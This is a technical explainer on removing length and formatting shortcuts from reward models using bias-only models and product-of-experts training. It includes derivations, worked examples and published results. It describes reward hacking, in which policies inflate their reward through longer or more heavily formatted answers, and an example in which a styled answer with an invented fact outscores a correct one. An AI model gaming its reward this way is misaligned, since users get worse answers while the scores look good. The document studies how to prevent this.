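# Choosing the bias-only model when removing shortcuts from reward models

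## Reward models, shortcuts and the idea of a bias-only model

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers use the score as a stand-in for human judgement, because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, has no answer key for a program to check against. To collect training data, they have a person read a prompt and two answers and pick the one they prefer. The prompt, the two answers and the choice form a *preference pair*. The reward model trains on many thousands of these pairs and learns to give the chosen answer the higher score.

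Labels can also come from sources other than paid annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three collections: 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions, 100,000 pairs labelled by upvotes on a technical question site, and 40,000 pairs in which software deliberately produced a better and a worse answer, for instance by adding an instruction to be unhelpful.

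### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually built from an existing language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes removing the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next word, and training the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

People supply choices and the network supplies scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Then

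P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). This depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt has no effect.

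The formula includes only labels and scores, not the reasons for the labels, so any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not it makes an answer better. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the labels without improving the answer, while a *quality signal* is one that does make the answer better for that prompt. Preference data may not be enough to distinguish the two. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same choices. Collecting more choices of the same kind does not settle which function is right.

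This would matter less if reward models only ranked answers that already existed. Their main use is in *policy training*, where a language model (the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible policy under that objective has a known form:

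π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The exponential magnifies small errors in the score. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.1 to the score of one of two equally good answers that the starting model writes equally often. Under Bradley-Terry, that answer is preferred only 52.5% of the time, but with β at 0.05, the optimal policy writes it e² times as often as the other, or about seven times. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for the general phenomenon of a score rising while the quality it was supposed to track stays the same or falls.

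### Length, then formatting

Length was the first shortcut to get sustained attention. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the rule "the longer answer wins" agrees with the label 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, which is a mild imbalance. The imbalance was mildest in the human comparisons, yet the reward model they trained on that dataset gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72 across several answers to the same prompt, and it picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. They also followed individual pairs through training. The pairs on which the model was confident were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred, and its confident mistakes mostly came from choosing the longer answer when the shorter one was preferred.

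The results of policy training matched what the formula predicts. On the same task, average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and when the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding only length, up to a target. This policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favour long answers, so the near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, but the 2% figure does not depend on their judgments.

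A longer answer may still carry more information, as the same researchers acknowledge, and someone who asks for installation steps wants all of them. The length shortcut is hard to remove in large part because length is a sign of quality on some prompts and a shortcut on others.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested various preference models for formatting bias. They took answers that contained bold text, lists, emojis or other such patterns, removed the pattern, and had the models compare the two versions. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5% of cases for bold text and 86.75% for emojis. FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, chose it 95.5% of the time for bold text but only 15% for emojis, so a single model can be biased toward one pattern and against another.

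Very little data is enough to cause this bias. The same team trained a reward model on a dataset from which they had removed every example with the pattern, and it favoured bold text 57.5% of the time. After they mixed in pairs in which the bold version was always preferred, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 88%.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows how such a preference can put a false answer ahead of a correct one. The prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer has bold phrases, several paragraphs and a cheerful opening, and it invents an "autumn hormone". The other explains the colour change correctly in two plain sentences. The reward model FsfairX gave the first answer −3.0312 and the second −3.0468. This gap of 0.0156 corresponds to a probability of only 50.4% that the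 first answer is preferred. But a developer who uses the reward model to label new pairs keeps only the order of the scores, so the answer with the invented hormone enters the next training set as the preferred one.

Newer reward models still have a length bias, but in some of them it now favors shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise correct one (171 words on average) or a wordy correct one (477 words). An older model did better when the correct answer was wordy. Several recent ones did worse, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for verbosity when curating the training data. The length shortcut therefore can't be assumed to favor longer answers. Length and formatting are still standard targets for shortcut removal. For example, *BiasReducer*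 (September 2026) includes a test made of pairs in which the human voter chose the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting.

### A second model to absorb the shortcuts

Cleaning the data, the obvious remedy, has had disappointing results. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the human comparisons, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On the machine-made pairs, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing removed the correlation and left a usable model only on the upvote data, where accuracy fell by eight points.

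Subtracting a length penalty from the reward can cause other problems. When Lamparth and colleagues did this in policy training, answers became shorter as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and made more errors on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these side effects appeared without the penalty. Shortcuts tend to come in correlated groups, so when training discourages one, the policy can come to rely more on a related one.

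Another remedy leaves the data unchanged and adds a second, deliberately crude model during training, called the *bias-only model*. Suppose its only input is the length of each answer. On the upvote data, it could learn only that the longer answer wins about 60% of the time. Training adds its score to that of the *main model*, the reward model the developer intends to keep, and computes the loss from the sum. This method is called a *product of experts*. Where the bias-only model already predicts a choice from length, the loss falls less if the main model learns length too. Before policy training, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses the main model's score alone.

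The idea of a bias-only model comes from older research on natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, one premise in the Stanford dataset (SNLI) describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis is that she is not taking money for any of her sticks. The task is meant to require both sentences, but in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the test set correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use "nobody" and "not" for contradictions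 and to write longer sentences for neutral cases. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six.

At that stage, the hypothesis-only classifier was a diagnostic. Researchers could use it to find and delete the easy examples, but Gururangan and colleagues warned against this because models also learn real inference from them. For example, "animal" is a giveaway word for hypotheses that follow from the premise, but inferring "animal" from "dog" is also valid.

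In 2019, three groups used such classifiers to train better ones. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used the term "bias-only model" and tried the method on inference, questions about images and reading comprehension. In the reading comprehension experiment, the test passages contained planted sentences that resembled the question but did not answer it. The first bias-only model scored each sentence by how many distinctive words it shared with the question. Training with the product of experts raised the main model's score on the planted passages from 42.5 to 44.4. The researchers then rebuilt the bias-only model to ignore pronouns and numbers, since the planted sentences never shared those with the question, and the score reached 47.2. With the same main model and training rule, the better-fitted bias-only model more than doubled the gain. Both versions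 lowered the score on ordinary passages, where the shortcut had been helping, by about two points.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, were more explicit about the danger. They wrote that the features that carry a bias in text also carry meaning, and that the problem is the relation between feature and label in a particular dataset. One of their crude models treated both sentences as unordered bags of words. It labelled 81% of SNLI correctly, but they did not attribute all of that accuracy to bias, since a bag of words still narrows down what a sentence can mean. If such a model captures some genuine understanding, training puts less pressure on the main model to learn it.

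Both of these groups trained the bias-only model first and froze it. This lets a developer check which pairs it gets right, and how, before training the main model. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the two models together, which saves a stage. They gave the bias-only model its own loss, so that it still learned to predict labels from its restricted input as it would if trained separately, and they blocked that loss from altering any parts the two models shared. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% on a fact-checking test balanced to make shortcuts useless, without falling on the ordinary test. Freezing does, however, avoid the risk that the main model picks up the shortcut early in joint training, before the bias-only model has captured much.

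*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to reward models by training a large main model and a small bias-only model together with a single shared loss. That loss does not assign the shortcut to either model, so which one learns it has to depend on how the two models differ.

Developers can make the bias-only model differ from the main reward model in three ways. They can build it from named features, such as the length of an answer or the number of bold phrases in it. They can use a small or briefly trained network, expecting it to learn the easy patterns on its own. Or they can add noise to the input or shorten it, so that little more than the coarse patterns remains.

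The bias-only model determines what the main model loses, and a poor choice can remove too little or too much. If a length-based model doesn't capture a preference for bold text, that preference stays in the main model as a *leftover shortcut*, which policy training can exploit. If a small network learns to recognise that an answer covers every installation step, the main model may lose that ability when the developer discards the network. This loss of a real quality signal is called *over-stripping*. It can leave a main model that looks well debiased on a length test but scores incomplete instructions as highly as complete ones.

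## How adding the two scores divides the credit

A product of experts changes one line of reward-model training. For each preference pair, let Dm be the main model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let Db be the same gap for the bias-only model. An ordinary reward model minimises −log σ(Dm). The product of experts minimises

−log σ(Dm + Db).

The name comes from odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of D means the odds are e^D to 1 that the preferred answer wins, so adding two gaps multiplies the corresponding odds.

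Shen and colleagues instead write the combination as a softmax over the sum of the two outputs' logarithms. That form comes from classifiers, whose outputs are probabilities. Reward scores can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with one output for length and another for quality, and adds the two scores directly, as in the formula above.

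### How hard each pair pushes the main model

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so the gradient of the loss with respect to Dm has size

1 − σ(Dm + Db).

This is the probability that the combined model gives to the wrong answer. The larger it is, the harder the pair pushes the main model to widen its gap. The table gives the push for three values of Db, for a main model that has learned nothing about the pair (Dm = 0) and for one that already strongly favours the preferred answer (Dm = 3).

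| Db | Bias-only probability for the preferred answer | Push at Dm = 0 | Push at Dm = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Suppose the bias-only model scores answers only by length. At Db = 2, the preferred answer is much longer and the bias-only model is confidently right, so the pair updates the main model about a quarter as strongly as in ordinary training. At Db = 0, the answers are equally long and the bias-only model favors neither, so the update is the same as in ordinary training. At Db = −2, the shorter answer was preferred and the bias-only model is confidently wrong. The update is strongest in this case, and it stays substantial even after the main model ranks the pair correctly. To lower the loss on such pairs, the main model has to learn whatever made the shorter answer preferable. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020),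 in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, give the same three-case analysis with a small network as the bias-only model.

The main model learns little about length from the pairs in the top row, but it also learns little else from them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues point out that when the bias-only model is fully certain and correct, the gradient is zero and the pair drops out of training. They attribute part of their loss of accuracy on ordinary test data to this reduction in effective training data.

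He and colleagues also rewrite the loss in a way that makes its effect easier to see. For a preference pair, their version comes to

−log σ(Dm + Db) = −log σ(Dm) − log σ(Db) + log A,

where A is the probability that the two models would pick the same answer if each chose at random according to its own odds. With the bias-only model frozen, the middle term is constant. What remains is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on agreement, and the penalty applies whether or not the bias-only model has a good reason for its prediction.

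### What is left for the main model

The gradient describes a single step. To find where training ends up, take one prompt with answers A and B, and suppose that a share q of labellers would choose A. Measure both gaps as A minus B, whichever answer won. The average loss is then

−q log σ(Dm + Db) − (1 − q) log σ(−Dm − Db).

Its derivative with respect to Dm is σ(Dm + Db) − q, which is zero when σ(Dm + Db) = q. With Db frozen, this gives

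Dm = log(q / (1 − q)) − Db.

The term log(q / (1 − q)) is the full preference log-odds, which is the score gap a perfectly fitted ordinary reward model would have. So the best main model is the ordinary reward model minus the bias-only model. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, state the same result for classifiers, where the best main model's probabilities are proportional to the true probabilities divided by the bias-only model's probabilities.

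This derivation holds whether or not Db is a shortcut. Suppose 88% of labellers choose a complete set of installation steps over a set with one step missing, which is a log-odds of about 2. If the bias-only model gives the complete answer a lead of 1.5, the main model keeps a lead of 0.5, whether the 1.5 came from counting words or from detecting the missing step. If the bias-only lead is 2.5, the main model's gap is −0.5, so it ranks the incomplete answer higher. Xiong and colleagues prove the general rule that the main model reverses the more probable label exactly when the bias-only model overestimates that label's probability.

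A real network only approximates this optimum, because its data are finite and the same weights produce its scores for every pair. But the subtraction still happens in practice. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained a fairly strong small network on its own, froze it, and then trained a larger one in a product with it. The larger network always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They think the small network had probably learned far more than the bias, so the larger one avoided valid ways of doing the task.

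### A worked example with length

The following numbers are an illustration, in a linear approximation. Suppose the labellers' choices follow

log-odds = 1.0 × quality gap + 0.5 × length gap.

The 0.5 is the shortcut. Suppose also that answer quality rises by 0.6 on average for each unit of length.

A length-only model trained alone has no access to quality, so length has to stand in for it. The model learns a slope of 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 1.1. (An exact logistic fit would give a somewhat lower figure, because the variation in quality that length doesn't predict acts as noise.) Subtracting this from the full log-odds leaves

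Dm = 1.0 × quality gap − 0.6 × length gap.

The developer wanted a length coefficient of zero but got a penalty of 0.6 per unit. If an answer is two units longer than its rival and better by 1.0, the main model scores it at 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 relative to the rival, and so ranks the worse answer higher. In policy training, the policy could raise its reward by cutting content if quality fell by less than 0.6 per unit of length removed.

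The right amount to subtract would have been 0.5. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's "linear reliance" on a feature as the feature's coefficient in a regression that includes all the features of interest. When the regression includes both quality and length, length's coefficient is 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 times length leaves the coefficient on quality unchanged. But a developer who could measure quality well enough to include it in a regression would hardly need a reward model. If length is the only feature, its coefficient is 1.1 again.

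Length and quality are correlated in real data, though nobody knows in general how much quality changes with length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that annotators are told to choose the more informative answer, and that more detailed answers are usually longer. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which discusses reward models that score single steps of a mathematical solution, similarly notes that a very short step often fails to convey valid reasoning.

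Accuracy on preference pairs may not show whether a developer has subtracted too much. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve that predicts reward from length alone, then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with that curve. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of their test pairs. Accuracy fell on those pairs and rose on the others. They take this as evidence that the model had discarded the shortcut, and it may have, but a model with a length penalty of 0.6 would show the same pattern.

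### Training both models at once

Freezing the bias-only model at least fixes Db before the main model starts training. Shen and colleagues train the two models jointly, with a shared loss that depends only on the sum Dm + Db. The loss therefore has the same gradient with respect to Dm and Db, and a preference for length can move from one model to the other without changing the loss.

In the worked example, the two scores must add up to 1.0 × quality gap + 0.5 × length gap. The developer wants the main model to give length a weight of 0 and the bias-only model to give it a weight of 0.5. But respective weights of 0.5 and 0, or −0.6 and 1.1, would fit the data equally well. This problem arises whenever the main model can also detect length, as any model that reads the whole answer can.

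The split depends on how training proceeds. In a simplified case, each model has a single weight on length, both weights start at zero, and training uses plain gradient descent. The weights receive the same gradient at every step, so they grow in proportion to their learning rates. With equal rates, the main model ends up with 0.25 of the 0.5. If the bias-only model learns three times as fast, the main model ends up with 0.125. Shen and colleagues describe a ratio of about three as typical, but the rates they list for their experiments have a ratio of only 1.6, which would leave the main model with 0.19 in this simplified case. Their bias-only model is also much smaller than the main one and reads noisy input, and real networks don't keep length in a single weight, so these figures aren't estimates for real training. They do show why a faster bias-only model can learn most of a shortcut and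 still leave some of it in the main model.

In 2020, Clark and colleagues tested what happens when the two models are the same size. They trained two copies of the same network together, and the copy they kept often did worse than a network trained without debiasing. The copy meant to learn simple patterns often matched or outperformed the other on ordinary data, which suggests that it had learned complex patterns too.

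Developers can add a rule that determines the split. *ODIN* adds a term to the loss that pushes the correlation between the length output and actual length towards 1, and the correlation between the quality output and length towards 0. Zheng and colleagues add similar terms, although they multiply the two outputs instead of summing them. In the worked example, however, this rule brings back the length penalty. The part of the log-odds that has no correlation with length is 1.0 × quality − 0.6 × length, which still depends on length because the −0.6 is needed to cancel the tendency of better answers to be longer.

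Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' version of joint training, in which the bias-only model has its own loss, produces the same result in a different way. In the example, the bias-only model would move toward 1.1, and the main model would adjust in response, toward −0.6.

Clark and colleagues' 2020 method gives the small network a lightly weighted loss of its own and adds a constraint that each network's final layer must predict the label as well as it can without the other. If both networks carry the same piece of information, the product counts it twice and gives it too much weight, so training can lower the loss by removing it from one of them. On a visual question test in which the common answers to each type of question change between training and testing, accuracy was 66.1% with the constraint and 37.3% without it, before a further step that rules out implausible answers. The constraint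 added less than half a point on language inference and lowered accuracy by up to one point on photographs of animals against misleading backgrounds.

### The independence assumption

Why expect subtraction to isolate the good part of the score in the first place? The argument that Clark and colleagues gave in 2019 begins by splitting the input into the shortcut features b, which the bias-only model reads, and the remaining content s. For a label c, Bayes' rule gives

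P(c | s, b) ∝ P(c | s) · P(b | c, s).

The next step is an assumption. Once the label is known, the content carries no further information about the shortcut, so P(b | c, s) can be replaced by P(b | c). A second use of Bayes' rule then gives

P(c | s, b) ∝ P(c | s) · P(c | b) / P(c).

If the bias-only model supplies P(c | b), the main model only has to supply P(c | s), the prediction from content without the shortcut. For preference pairs in random order, each position wins half the time, so the factor P(c) can be ignored. In log-odds, the product becomes the sum of a content part and a shortcut part, and subtracting the shortcut part leaves the content part.

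Adding the scores assumes that the input can be split into a part that carries the bias and a part that doesn't. Clark and colleagues concede that it is usually impossible to build a view of the data that excludes the bias. Length is a clear example, since a model can't read an answer without also receiving its length. They therefore train the main model on the full input and rely on the product to push it towards acting as P(c | s).

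The independence premise is the more serious problem. For a length shortcut, it means that among pairs in which answer A won, how much longer A was is unrelated to how much better it was. This is false in the worked example, where quality rises with length. Looking only at pairs with the same label weakens that link but does not generally remove it. P(c | b) therefore gives length credit for quality that P(c | s) already includes. The main model can correct this double counting only by learning a negative coefficient on length, which is where the −0.6 comes from.

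The assumption was easier to defend in the inference research where the method began. Crowd workers there received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so the label could influence the choice of a word like "not" separately from the rest of the meaning. He and colleagues explicitly treat the meaningful features as an effect of the label. In preference data, someone chooses the label after reading two finished answers, and both length and quality can affect the choice. Even if length and quality were unrelated across all pairs, they would be related among pairs with the same label. For example, if a much shorter answer won, it was probably a good deal better.

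Clark and colleagues built a synthetic test to see what happens when independence fails. They put a token at the start of each hypothesis in an inference dataset. In 80% of examples the token matched the label nine times out of ten, and in the rest it was random. A marker at the end of the hypothesis showed which kind of example it was. The bias-only model read only the first token, but the main model could also read the marker.

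When the marker showed that the token was random, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only prediction by subtracting it from its own output. At test time, when all tokens were random, it gave the label named by the token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given 33%. Overall accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 63.2% without debiasing and 78.9% for a model trained on data in which the token was always random.

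A reward model could have the same problem on prompts that ask for a one-word answer. If labellers ignore length on those prompts, a bias-only model whose only input is length will still add 1.1 per unit, so the main model has to learn −1.1 per unit there to cancel it. The main model keeps that penalty after the developer discards the bias-only model.

### Learned weights, an added loss and calibration

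Clark and colleagues' own remedy is to let training decide how far to rely on the bias-only model for each example. Their "learned-mixin" method replaces Dm + Db with

Dm + g(x) · Db,

where g(x) is a non-negative weight computed from the main model's internal state. On the synthetic test this worked well. The weight went to zero where the token was random and to about 1.9 elsewhere, and accuracy rose to 75.8%.

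But the main model can also learn the shortcut and set the weight close to zero. This happened on the reading comprehension test with planted sentences, where the average weight was 0.13 and the score was 42.3, no better than without debiasing. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty on uncertain output from the weighted bias-only model. The average weight rose to 5.16 and the score to 51.8, while the score on ordinary passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9. They acknowledge that they chose the penalty's strength using the test set, and the best value varied from 0.005 to 2 between tasks. A developer without a trustworthy test of the shortcut would have little basis for choosing the strength.

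Learned weighting doesn't separate length from quality either. In the worked example, a constant weight g leaves the main model with a length coefficient of 0.5 − 1.1g. A weight of about 0.45 would bring this to zero, but every value of g gives the same loss because the main model compensates. The penalty on uncertainty pushes the weight upwards, and at g = 2 the length coefficient would be −1.7.

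A simpler repair is to add the ordinary loss, −log σ(Dm), to the combined one. The main model then has to predict the labels reasonably well by itself, and pairs that the bias-only model already gets right still contribute to training. However, some of the shortcut returns. In Sanh and colleagues' inference experiments, adding the ordinary loss raised accuracy on ordinary data from 81.4% to 83.3% but lowered it from 56.4% to 41.4% on examples where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the linear example, giving the ordinary loss a share α of the total has the same effect as shrinking the bias-only model to 1 − α of its size. A share of about 0.55 would remove the length effect exactly, but that share can't be determined from the preference data.

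Calibration corrects a different fault. The argument for the product requires the bias-only model to output the real P(c | b), but a network can be much too confident. Suppose it gives the longer answer a 95% chance of winning, a gap of 2.9, on pairs where the longer answer actually wins 70% of the time, a gap of 0.8. The main model then has to correct the total with a gap of −2.1, which penalises the longer answer. Overfitting can have a similar effect, because a bias-only model that has memorised its training pairs predicts them correctly and with high confidence without having found any shortcut.

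Xiong and colleagues prove that, once the calibration error passes a threshold, any further increase makes the debiased model less accurate. The threshold is lower when the correct label is itself uncertain, which suggests that preference data, where people often disagree, would be sensitive to the problem. Their remedy is to calibrate the bias-only model after training it and before training the main model. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the bias-only model's scores by a single fitted number, about 3.5 in the example above. This changes the model's confidence but not which answer it favours. A more flexible method, Dirichlet calibration, fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities and can change the predictions as well.

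On a fact-checking test balanced against shortcuts, the product of experts scored 62.0% with an uncalibrated bias-only model, 63.3% after temperature scaling and 65.9% after Dirichlet calibration. On an inference test that targets the word-overlap shortcut, Dirichlet calibration raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 70.7%, though individual runs varied by about as much as the gain. Dirichlet calibration made no difference on one test of hypothesis-only bias. When combined with learned weighting, calibration lowered accuracy on the word-overlap test from 65.5% to 62.7%. The theory doesn't cover that combination, because the learned weight changes which bias-only model is best. Results on image classification were inconsistent.

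Calibration makes the bias-only model accurate about how often the longer answer wins, but it doesn't measure how much of that advantage comes from longer answers being better. In the worked example, the length-only model with a slope of 1.1 is already well calibrated, and the main model trained with it still penalises length by 0.6.

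## Bias-only models built from length and formatting features

The easiest bias-only model to inspect is a short formula. A program measures a few properties of each answer: its length in tokens, its number of paragraphs, list items, headers and bold phrases, perhaps the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. The bias-only score is a weighted sum of these measurements, or a curve fitted to them, and nothing else about the answer enters the calculation. For a preference pair, the gap is

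Db = w₁ · Δf₁ + w₂ · Δf₂ + …

where each Δf is the preferred answer's measurement minus the rejected answer's. Fitting the weights to the labels is ordinary logistic regression. Suppose the fit gives 0.4 for every 100 tokens and 0.2 for every bold phrase. An answer that is 150 tokens longer than its rival and has three more bold phrases then leads by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% chance of winning.

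A developer can read these weights before training the main model and notice, for example, that bold text counts for more than expected. The formula can detect a missing installation step only through the few dozen words the step would have added. This makes severe over-stripping less likely than with a network that reads the text, although removing the effect of length alone can still remove some of the signal for quality, as the worked example showed.

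The formula depends on the designer being able to name the shortcut and on the shortcut's effect on the labels having the assumed shape, such as a straight line. Researchers have put more work into the shape, but naming the shortcut is probably the harder problem.

### From a straight line to a fitted curve

A length penalty assumes that length bias is linear, subtracting a fixed amount per character from a finished reward model's score, so the hundredth extra character lowers the score as much as the first. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used 0.001 per character as their baseline, which takes half a point off an answer that is 500 characters longer than its rival. That can be a lot for one reward model and almost nothing for another whose scores are more spread out. To test how sensitive reward models were to length, they had five language models answer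 normally, briefly and at length, and measured how much the win rates changed. For a reward model called Eurus-RM-7b, this measure was 37.8% both with and without the penalty.

A linear length penalty will also be wrong at any slope if the bias isn't linear in length. Suppose the bias rises by one point over the first 100 tokens and then stays flat. A penalty of 0.2 points per 100 tokens removes only 0.1 points of the 0.5-point advantage that a 100-token answer has over a 50-token one. Between answers of 300 and 600 tokens, which have the same bias, it penalizes the longer one by 0.6 points.

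Huang and colleagues instead estimate the bias as a curve over length. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To find the bias at a given length, they take scored answers of similar length and fit a straight line through the scores, giving more weight to the answers closest in length. They repeat the fit several times with less weight on outliers, then subtract the fitted value from the score. The procedure needs no training or labels, and correcting 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor. On Eurus-RM-7b, it reduced the measure of sway to 11.8%.

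They then applied it to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the straight-line penalty. The average strength of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The penalty reduced it only to 0.21, partly because some models already favoured short answers and the penalty strengthened that preference.

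The curve's advantage was less clear when the corrected scores were used in training. Huang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to pick the better and worse answer in each pair, then trained a language model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning step. With a Llama 3 model and FsfairX as the reward model, the length-adjusted win rate was 41.8% with the original scores, 50.0% with the penalty and 51.4% with the curve. Across their four combinations of language model and reward model, the crude penalty achieved between about 40% and 85% of the curve's gain, so a better shape helps, but much of the benefit comes from correcting for length at all.

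The method also assumes that the true reward gap between two answers averages zero whatever their lengths, and a better curve can't fix the correction when this is false. It is false in the worked example, so subtracting the fitted curve would bring back the length penalty of 0.6 per unit. Huang and colleagues provide a constant that scales down the correction in such cases, but a developer still has to know what value to give it. Shinoda and colleagues later re-tested the method and found that it lost accuracy on pairs where the more heavily styled answer was correct.

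### Learning the curve during training

In a paper published at ACL in July 2026, Zhao and colleagues moved the curve into reward model training, using a three-stage method.

The first step is to train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, leaving its length bias in place so that it can be measured. The second is to freeze that model's scores and train a small network to predict them from length alone. The network turns the token count into 32 numbers, much as a language model encodes a word's position, and passes them through a few layers to a single output. Training maximises the correlation between this output and the actual score. Correlation ignores scale, so the network only has to match the shape of the curve relating score to length.

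In the third stage, the reward model trains again with the loss

−log σ(Dm) + |ρ(r, r̂)|,

where ρ is the correlation, across a batch of answers, between the reward model's scores r and the small network's predictions r̂. The first term keeps the model accurate on the preference labels and the second pushes its scores away from the length curve. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so that when the reward model drops one dependence on length and picks up another, the small network can find it.

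The fitted curve rose steeply and almost in a straight line for answers under about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped slightly. A single slope would not have fit the whole curve. However, the data came from fairly short assistant dialogues, and the bend may lie elsewhere for other reward models.

The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The last column is calculated from the other two, ignoring ties and using the fact that the preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs.

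| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | How often it picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

The ordinary model exaggerated the labellers' preference for longer answers. The fitted curve reduced the rate to 57%, close to the labellers' own 58%, while the penalty and *ODIN* removed only a small part of the excess. It is unclear whether 57% is the right figure, because the labellers' rate reflects both a taste for padding and sound judgement that some longer answers were better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%.

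The models trained on these scores improved. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for *ODIN*. With DPO, the win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174. Scores on separate tests of conversation and instruction-following also rose slightly, which suggests the method didn't remove much real quality. A reward model built on Gemma 2 showed similar gains.

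### Which methods are products of experts

The length penalty and the local regression both subtract from the scores of a finished reward model, so neither changes what the network has learned. Zhao and colleagues do change the network, but they don't combine their small model's output with the main model's score inside the preference loss. The second term in that loss decorrelates the score from length, so their method is related to the product of experts but isn't an example of it.

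*ODIN* is a product of experts because it adds its length and quality scores inside the loss, but its bias-only model is learned rather than set by a formula. Both scores are weighted sums of the same internal representation, so the length score could in principle draw on anything in the text, and only the correlation terms tie it to length. Another term pushes the dot product of the two sets of weights toward zero (making them orthogonal). Setting the quality weights to zero would satisfy these extra terms perfectly, so training also fixes the norm of each set.

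With this arrangement, on about 22,000 pairs from the OpenAssistant collection of human-written conversations, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some length bias remained, however. Accuracy was 82.4% where the longer answer had won and 45.4% where the shorter one had, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary model. The longer answer had won 66% of these pairs, so by the same calculation as before, the debiased model still picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, down from 78% for the ordinary model.

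A score can have no correlation with length and still favour the longer answer in three pairs out of four, probably because the correlation pools answers to many different prompts. If prompts that draw long answers also tend to get lower scores, that can cancel out the preference for longer answers in the pooled correlation, while the preference remains within each prompt. Policy training compares answers to the same prompt, so the preference within a prompt is the one that causes harm. A developer who uses a correlation to check for remaining shortcuts should compute it on the differences in score and length between paired answers.

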